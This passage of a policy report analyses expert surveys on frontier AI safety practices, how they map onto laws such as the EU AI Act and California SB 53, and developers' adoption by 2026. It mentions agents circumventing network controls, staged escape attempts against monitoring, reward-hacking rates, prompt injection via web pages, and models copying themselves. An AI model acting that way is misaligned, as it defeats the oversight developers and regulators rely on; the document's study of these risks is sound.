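A different group of outsiders might also have agreed less. Among the 25 respondents who answered questions on CBRN weapons, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. (Mauro quotes her as saying that 70% thought AI already increased the risk and 33% thought it would within two to three years, which adds up to more than 100%.) She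 was comparing the result with conversations, not another survey, but she identified a group worth polling. National security officials' job is to look for threats, so their agreement that AI is dangerous is less informative than agreement from biologists would be.

A poll with a different sponsor also found concern about cyberattacks. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 79% of 105 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up attacks. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it gains from such worries too. But its interests differ from those of an AI safety charity, so the agreement is more persuasive than a second survey from the same funder would be.

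The national security survey also shows that a narrow panel can overlook a topic. None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey covered military use, but 96% of the national security respondents thought that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear questions, 72% wanted measures to build trust between countries, such as sharing information about AI in nuclear command systems. Outsiders have so far suggested some practices to add to the specialists' list and given little reason to remove any.

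### Making a panel easier to check

Researchers could publish the invitation list, or at least the number of people invited from each organisation and field. They should also say whether they found each group through publications, nominations or personal contacts. If 98% of personal contacts supported audits and 70% of people found through publications did, readers would see the effect of the researchers' network. A full list of names could help someone identify anonymous respondents in a small group, so researchers can ask for permission to publish names in the invitation.

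Critics could nominate some of the panel's members. A team with 90 places might give 30 to people chosen by scholars of AI ethics, researchers in science and technology studies, and sceptics of existential risk. The same critics should write some of the survey statements, because if one community writes them all, even a diverse panel can miss issues that community overlooked. The team should report how many nominees declined, and ask them why.

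Reporting results by subgroup would show whether groups disagree despite a high average. The researchers should choose the subgroups before seeing the answers and print the number of people next to every percentage. Useful divisions include field, employer, main funder, and whether someone has answered an earlier survey of this kind. Asking about earlier surveys would take a few seconds and let readers compare newcomers with repeat respondents. If a subgroup is too small to protect anonymity, the researchers can merge it with a similar one or publish only the result of the comparison.

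## Using survey results in law and policy

A legislator who trusts a panel's answers still has to turn them into rules. Agreement among specialists that developers should report accidents doesn't settle what counts as an accident, who should receive the report or what should happen to a company that fails to report one.

### Four steps from practice to law

Schuett and colleagues proposed a model in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on those practices, and legislators write the standards into law. They thought their 2023 survey could inform the best practices, the standards and the legislation.

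While companies are still experimenting with incident reporting, one might report only security breaches and another might include near misses. A survey can collect such practices into a list, which each company can check for things it doesn't yet do. It can then measure whether specialists want a practice to spread. The specialists surveyed agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other developers, with a mean response of 1.7 on the scale from −2 to 2.

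The statement didn't define "near miss", and a standards body needs a definition. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An agent that finds its own way around a network restriction has caused a control incident. If a hostile web page tricks the agent into doing this, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

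A survey could have tested those definitions on specialists. The agencies instead used existing cybersecurity frameworks, experience from secure tests of frontier models, and comments from a task group that works on containing AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Legislators then have to choose which companies must report, how fast and under what penalty. A panel could also help with these choices, for example by rating deadlines of one day, three days and two weeks. The 2023 survey didn't include such options.

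Governments also don't have to take the steps in order, and Schuett and colleagues note that the steps often run in parallel. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and left the details to a code of practice. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and people were still debating how to carry it out a year later. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. When the law comes first, officials mostly need help with details, so a survey of broad principles doesn't help them much.

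A voluntary practice might also become enforceable without a technical standard or a new law if companies publicly promise to follow it. In September 2026, leading AI companies made public promises at the White House about internal controls and outside auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks such a promise.

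### Who cited whom

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, more than five months after the 2023 survey closed. The guide recommends many of the same practices, but none of its seven footnotes cites the survey. The government thanks the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, for contributing to the guide. One footnote cites a paper led by survey co-author Markus Anderljung on how training data can make a model more dangerous.

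So the researchers had a way to reach the officials, but that doesn't show that the survey's percentages changed anything. According to the guide, leading companies had already committed in July 2023 to six of the nine processes it describes. The survey's statements also came partly from company practice, so the guide and the survey would look alike even if nobody who wrote the guide had read the survey. The guide also covers labels for AI-generated material and audits of training data, neither of which was among the survey's 50 statements.

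The guide covers the practices it shares with the survey in much more detail. The survey's statement on audits was one sentence long, while the guide recommends giving outside evaluators enough time, the ability to retrain the model for testing, and access to versions without safeguards. It also suggests letting them discuss their results, except where that would reveal trade secrets or cause harm. The survey can't support any of these details, because respondents never saw them.

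The survey and the guide recommend different rules for pausing. The survey's statement was that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Under the guide, developers should set risk thresholds in advance, agree on safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without those safeguards in place. Suppose a model turns out to be good at planning cyberattacks, and its developer has all the agreed safeguards in place. The developer could carry on under the guide if the remaining risk is acceptable, but might have to stop under the survey's statement. If an official cited the panel's 92% support for pausing to defend the guide, they would be citing support for a different rule.

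Uuk and colleagues' 2024 survey lists the UK guide as a source for at least ten of its 27 measures, and for at least five of those it also lists the 2023 survey. A minister who used the 2024 ratings to defend the guide would therefore be relying on a list drawn partly from the guide, although the ratings were the respondents' own.

Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the 2024 survey, was involved in the EU's code of practice, which the survey was meant to inform. According to a footnote, the survey began before his involvement and was unrelated to it. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the EU published the code's first draft, so that draft could not have drawn on the published results. Stronger evidence of influence would be a new measure in a later draft with a citation of the survey, or a drafter's statement that the results had changed their mind.

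### Endorsed practices that became legal duties

Several practices that specialists endorsed are now legal duties, or soon will be. The table lists only the main duties, most of which apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Law or code | Date | Main duties | Similar practices in the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models | Risk assessments, dangerous capability evaluations, incident reports, information security |
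| EU code of practice (a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act) | Published July 2025 | Adopt a safety framework and, with exceptions, use outside evaluators | Third-party audits |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publication of risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
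| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | Third-party audits |

The overlap doesn't show that the surveys caused any of these laws, and there is good reason to think they didn't cause one of the main duties. California and New York both require developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. No statement in the 2023 survey asked for one. The closest were separate statements about pausing, publishing an alignment strategy and saying how much risk a company would accept. Before either state passed its law, sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier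 AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Specialists' support also didn't determine which duties came first. Audits had 98% support in 2023, but California's law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and Illinois's audits begin two years after California's duties took effect. Publishing a document is cheaper for a company than letting in an outside auditor, and a legislature has to weigh that cost even if a survey doesn't cover it.

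### Three versions of an outside audit

By late 2026, US policymakers had several forms of outside scrutiny to consider, and a lobbyist could cite the 98% figure in support of any of them.

- In the White House commitment, companies choose their own auditor, who checks whether they have put their internal controls in place and given a team the power to run them.
- Illinois requires an independent audit every year.
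- A draft federal bill from Anthropic would have evaluators who are registered with the Department of Commerce regularly review each developer and its models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that they would have to tell the department about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

The survey statement with 98% support was about auditing models before deployment, whereas a yearly audit might come months after a release. The White House commitment is closer to a separate statement on third-party audits of a company's governance, which had a lower mean score (1.3 compared with 1.8). That score is the more relevant one to cite in support of the commitment.

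A bill also contains provisions the survey didn't cover. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A specialist who strongly supports audits could favour the bill because it would create national evaluators, or oppose it because it might displace a stricter state rule.

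Schuett and colleagues similarly read too much into their results when they wrote that regulators could use them to decide which provisions to include in a law, such as a requirement to audit powerful systems before deployment. All 50 statements in the survey are about what "AGI labs should" do, not what governments should require. Someone might want every developer to commission audits but still expect a legal requirement to lead to cheap, superficial ones.

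They also applied the results to European standards for Article 9 of the AI Act, saying the findings highlighted the importance of internal auditors and chief risk officers. In the final Act, Article 9 covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, while general-purpose models have their own chapter. They argue that most of the practices would suit other companies too. That may be right, but the panel was asked about a handful of very large developers, and a small firm that sells recruitment software might not need a chief risk officer.

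### Opinions presented as facts

Uuk and colleagues usually write "perceived" effectiveness, but in their summary they also say that incident reporting "emerged as the most effective measure" across various risks, and that "effective regulation should mandate" reporting and independent oversight. Respondents had to assume that the law already required each measure, so nobody rated a voluntary version. The answers therefore can't show that a legal requirement would work better than a voluntary measure.

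Estimates of risk can change in the same way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that unrestricted AI development carries "a substantial probability of human extinction". One of his two sources is a survey by AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers for their own estimates. The medians of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the question didn't specify unrestricted development. Many people would call either figure substantial, but readers should know that it is an opinion about a broader outcome than extinction.

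His other source, a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, doesn't give a probability. Finke writes that a "plurality of leading figures in AI" from the United States and China have signed it, and uses this to justify his assumption that governments would take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. A list of signatures can't establish a plurality, since it doesn't count the people who declined to sign or never saw the statement. Even a small survey is better evidence, because the researchers can report how many people they asked.

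A fair citation of the 2023 result would read: "In 2023, 50 of 51 AI safety and governance specialists, about half of them employed by developers, agreed that developers should commission outside audits of powerful models before deployment. The researchers had invited 92 people and did not ask whether the law should require audits." This is less striking than "98% of experts support audits", but it will be harder for an opponent to discredit at a hearing.

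### Guidance that starts from testing

The UK's latest plan for best practice relies on a different kind of evidence, drawn from three years of testing and research on frontier models by the AI Security Institute, a government body, with companies and its US counterpart. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out which new practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. The institute wants to develop these practices with industry so that they can later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. In Schuett and colleagues' model, it is trying to move practices from the second step to the third.

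Testing can reveal things that a survey can't. Suppose the institute stages 20 attempts by an AI agent to escape a developer's controls, and the developer's monitoring catches 14. The developer then knows that its monitoring missed six, which specialists' general views on monitoring couldn't have shown. Testers can also notice new problems sooner. The institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but the 2023 statement about treating a company's internal use of a model like a public release was among the less popular.

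But testers see only what companies let them see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and they describe its arrangement with the companies as under threat. Because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, it might hesitate to recommend something they strongly dislike. An anonymous panel of specialists has less to lose, so the institute could ask one to rate its draft practices and name any it had left out. It could then publish the answers beside its test results, so that readers could see where specialists wanted more than the companies had agreed to.

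### Polling American and Chinese experts before a treaty

Finke writes mainly about how an international agreement to limit AI should end. He imagines that NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks what would have to happen before they raised the cap. As an early step, he proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and which methods would best address each one.

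He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected agreement within and across the two countries. Even narrow agreement could be useful. For instance, if both groups doubted that anyone could yet detect a deceptive model, negotiators could start with joint research on detection and leave aside whether deception is the greatest danger. The researchers would need to recruit both panels in the same way and test the translation. Otherwise, differences in recruitment or wording could be mistaken for differences between the countries.

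Finke also considers giving experts a formal role by raising the cap once a council of AI safety specialists approves. He notes that governments might weigh unemployment against the danger of uncontrollable AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall, and may not want to give up the decision. He also warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy any condition for raising the cap, whatever its purpose.

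The voting rule would matter as much as the experts' knowledge. If the United States and China each appointed 25 members, and raising the cap required 80% of the 50 to agree that it was safe, the change would need 40 votes. Either government could then block it by appointing 11 members who would vote no. If the requirement were only 50%, one country's 25 appointees could approve the change without any votes from the other's. Governments would therefore have a stronger reason to choose members for the answers they will give than anyone usually has when choosing respondents for an ordinary survey.

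Finke's final recommendation leaves governments to decide whether to raise the cap. During the five-year agreement, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, which would apply only if the signatories accepted them. He suggests that this organisation might become unnecessary if experts came to agree on what adequate preparation looks like. An annual survey with the same questions in both countries could show whether experts were moving towards agreement, without any single result triggering a change in the cap.

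## Checking the 2023 recommendations against what developers did

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues advised developers to look for gaps between their own practices and the panel's list. They doubted that any company followed every practice well enough, but they could check only what companies had made public. By December 2026 outsiders had more evidence, including two detailed assessments of the companies and the first accounts from evaluators who had worked inside OpenAI.

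### Turning a recommendation into something observable

Nobody can check whether a company would "pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" until they decide what to look for. There are three levels of evidence:

- **Promised:** the company's published policy names a capability and commits to stopping training if a model reaches it.
- **Reported:** the company says that it stopped a particular training run, when and why.
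- **Independently verified:** someone from outside, with access to the company's records, confirms that the run stopped.

A company can promise something and not do it. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. A company's internal practices can also go further than its written commitments.

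Every finding needs a date because companies rewrite their policies. A statement about Anthropic's pause pledge that was correct in May 2025 was wrong by March 2026. A company may also act on a recommendation without publishing evidence of it. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so outsiders can't grade that spending.

### Fourteen practices at five companies

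The most detailed evidence on what companies have promised is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

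The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest source on developers' conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The reviewers had to assume that official reports were truthful.

The percentages in the table are Stelling and colleagues' scores for the closest criterion, so they measure what developers promised. The match is often loose; for instance, the red teaming row uses a criterion about outside checks on safeguards against misuse. The letter grades come from the index's risk assessment area, which covers tests that companies carried out. A dash means the main findings of the two assessments give no separate result.

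| Practice (2023 score) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Conduct or later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations (1.88) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | Reported; no xAI data on automating AI research (June 2026) |
| Third-party model audits (1.80) | 25% | 50% | ≤10% | ≤10% | ≤10% | OpenAI announced new outside assessments (November 2026) |
| External red teams (1.76) | 25% | 10% | ≤10% | ≤10% | ≤10% | Already common at the first three (2023) |
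| Incident reports (1.7) | 10% | 90% | 50% | — | — | Legal duty in California (January 2026) |
| Pausing (1.61) | 50% | 50% | ≤25% | 50% | 50% | First four weakened pledges (by June 2026); first two reported partial pauses (August 2026) |
| Information security (1.48) | 40% | 40% | — | 10% | 0% | Too little disclosed to verify (June 2026) |
| Publishing risk assessments (1.43) | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (2025) |
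| Board risk committee (1.39) | 90% | 25% | ≤10% | ≤10% | ≤10% | No developer seemed to have one in 2023 |
| Chief risk officer (1.38) | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No developer seemed to have one in 2023 |
| Third-party governance audits (1.3) | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% | New White House promise on outside auditors (September 2026) |
| Internal audit team (1.29) | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | No developer seemed to have one in 2023 |
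| Treating internal use like release (0.97) | Urged to test earlier | — | Added to framework | — | — | Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents (July–August 2026) |
| Notifying a state body before deployment (0.90) | — | Promised above a set risk level | "Aims" to, above a set risk level | — | — | OpenAI limited a preview at the US government's request (by July 2026) |
| Scrutiny by other developers (0.72) | — | — | — | — | — | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models (2025) |

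Anthropic's percentages are for the version of its policy from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

The companies have promised least on practices that would give someone the standing to challenge management. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy doesn't make clear whether this person makes the decisions or checks the people who do. OpenAI has a safety committee on its board, and the board can reverse management's decisions. None of the five describes a proper internal audit function. Three years after Schuett and colleagues pointed out this gap, one company had clearly filled one part of it and another had filled a second part.

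### Why the scorers disagree

Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because the assessments count different things. They scored only what a framework commits a company to do. Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly than Google DeepMind's, which relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorers also give credit for published research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

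This can't be the whole explanation, because the index also grades frameworks separately. Those grades used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, yet Google DeepMind still scored higher than Meta, with a C against a C−. The index's reviewers saw newer versions of some frameworks and could weight the indicators as they liked. Stelling and colleagues found a gap of only one percentage point between the two companies, which a few different judgements among 65 could reverse.

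Small differences can also change the index's letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded each area, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by one step. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers differed.

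Even a reader who doesn't score the policies has to judge how firm their commitments are. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, writes that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain "firm pre-commitments" to halt or withhold deployment if safeguards are missing. Stelling and colleagues scored all three companies at 50% or lower on their commitments to halt, because the scoring considered exceptions and who has the final say.

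The assessments aren't independent of the 2023 survey either. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria include practices the survey found popular, and two of the index's seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, are among the survey's named respondents. Readers can still use the assessments to check whether companies adopted what the panel recommended, but a high score isn't separate evidence that the recommendations were good.

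Tests of the models themselves give different results again. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of how models behave as agents, which the start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google DeepMind models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. A regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe to deploy may learn more from such tests than from a framework, but can't learn from them whether anyone at the company has the power to stop a release.

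### The case of pausing

In 2023, 92% of respondents supported pausing when dangerous capabilities appear. Two years later, four of the five companies had made some version of this promise, all with qualifications. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its critical level of capability. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise wouldn't apply if a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage.

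Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar escape clause. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capability without them, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If three companies all have such a clause, a single careless developer can release the other two from their commitments, even though each clause looks reasonable for one company.

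In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when safeguards were inadequate. It published a long explanation, and Stelling and colleagues contrast it with companies that weakened their wording without a clear reason. Google DeepMind, for example, set a threshold for models that speed up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 pace. The next version of the threshold said "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

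By the summer, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement. But Anthropic and OpenAI had just endorsed having the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one too. All three wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None offered to pause before the others, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

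Participants at the 2023 workshop had predicted this reluctance to move first. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contribute money to avert a shared disaster. When players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capability is too dangerous and don't know what the others would do if they reached it.

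In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work unilaterally after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model by early December, so development had evidently resumed.

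These pauses only partly match what the panel endorsed. The 2023 statement was about detecting dangerous capabilities, whereas the companies acted after something had gone wrong. They stopped part of their work for weeks, and they reported the dates and scope themselves. Still, someone who tracked only written pledges would have concluded in July that developers would no longer pause, and two leading developers did so a month later.

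The episode can support either side of the argument about pledges. A company that keeps its discretion can respond to an incident that no policy foresaw. But its rivals can't plan around a decision it hasn't made yet, and a regulator has no commitment to hold it to if it decides to carry on.

### "Employee-like" access for evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The promise was more specific than the 2023 survey's statement on audits. It is also easier to check than most, because anyone can list what employees can normally access: internal documents and code, the messaging system, and colleagues who will answer questions.

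OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive details from the broad summary given to the public. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

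On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, so outsiders can judge how much weight to give its findings.

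Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

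Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He thinks it plausibly meets the weaker commitment that OpenAI made at the White House later that month. By December, OpenAI had delivered part of what Altman pledged.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay around the start of December describing steps the company had taken on its own. This is the company's own account, whereas some of the evaluators at OpenAI have described their access themselves.

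### Did the 2023 ranking predict adoption?

If companies had followed the panel's priorities, the practices near the top of the 2023 list should now be the most widely adopted. Nine of the 50 have a roughly matching criterion with clear results for all five companies. One way to test the prediction is to count how many of the five scored at least 50% on each:

- four companies for pausing and for publishing risk assessments
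- two for governance audits
- one each for model audits, a board risk committee and a chief risk officer
- none for external red teams, an internal audit team or stating how much risk the company will accept

The rank correlation between these counts and the 2023 order is about 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only nine practices, it would have to reach about 0.7 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Red teaming, which ranked fifth in 2023, lowers the correlation the most. Companies do a lot of it, but their frameworks hardly commit them to letting outsiders test their safeguards. A count of actual red-team exercises would probably have given a higher correlation.

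Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that companies had followed the panel, because some of the practices were already common in 2023. Practices that companies lacked then, such as the three governance structures, are a fairer test, but there is little evidence about them.

Some low-ranked practices later became prominent. Treating internal use of a model like a public release ranked 45th out of 50. By 2026, California required frameworks to cover internal use, Google DeepMind had added it to its own framework, and the index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before using a model widely inside the company rather than after. The survey's example of internal use in 2023 was writing code. Companies have since given agents far more to do inside their own systems, so a model can now cause serious trouble before it is released.

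Notifying a state body before deployment ranked 46th in the 2023 survey, and developer staff were the least keen on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model's capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive that restricted access to two Anthropic models. The government took the initiative in both cases.

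Scrutiny by other developers, which came 48th, is a weaker example, and the panel's doubts about it have held up fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but those models were already public, and the survey statement was about scrutiny before deployment. In 2026, scrutiny by nonprofits grew instead. Companies already worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, so they are unlikely to invite the competitors' own researchers.

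None of this makes the panel wrong, because a low score was not a forecast that the practice would fail.

### Cost, visibility and law

Cost explains some of the pattern, including why companies more readily promise to publish risk assessments than to let in auditors. Mengesha describes safety measures whose benefits spread across society while the costs fall on whoever adopts them. Suppose a measure costs a company $50 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million, and the company would have borne 5% of that harm, or $25 million. Society gains a net $450 million, but the company loses $25 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

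He applies this to preparing for failures that several companies and governments would have to handle together, which he thinks current policies neglect. He proposes a public registry of plans. An authority would describe a scenario, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers, and each developer, cloud provider and agency would file what it would do and when. Officials could then spot gaps and conflicts before a crisis. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if the agreed trigger occurred and it failed to act. Breaking a pledge to pause would then cost the company money, though companies that have just weakened their pledges may not volunteer.

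Internal audit may be so rare because it limits managers' freedom to decide. Mengesha argues that companies resist written triggers for this reason, particularly when they face competition. Money alone can't explain the rarity, since an audit team costs little compared with training a frontier model. Companies also have examples to copy, because banks and airlines have had such teams for decades. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the best existing commitments and typical ones was largest in governance. A company that combined every peer's best governance commitment would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

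Visibility also affects both what companies do and how well assessors can measure it. A company gets credit for a published policy, and outsiders can count it. Outsiders don't see most of a good security team's work, so companies gain less from it and assessors may miss it. Strong commitments can also be easier to write for a company that rarely has to act on them. A company other than these five scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because developers of less capable models face less pressure to carry out what they write.

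Law best explains some recent changes. Most leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". xAI had already made that change in August 2025, before the law took effect, so fear of fines can't be the only cause. Being based in a strict jurisdiction doesn't guarantee good practice either. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last in the 2026 index, although the EU gained its enforcement powers only after evidence collection for the index had ended.

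These explanations overlap, because a law can reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting a practice. An audit, for example, is less of a burden to a company when every rival has to commission one. This may be why Anthropic (2026) asked governments in June to make external evaluation and incident disclosure compulsory, four months after it dropped its promise to pause alone.

Illinois's audit requirement will allow a clearer test when it begins in 2028. If developers covered by the law start commissioning yearly audits that year and similar companies that aren't covered don't, the law is the likely cause. If all of these companies are already commissioning yearly audits by 2027, customers, insurers or the incidents of 2026 may have mattered more.
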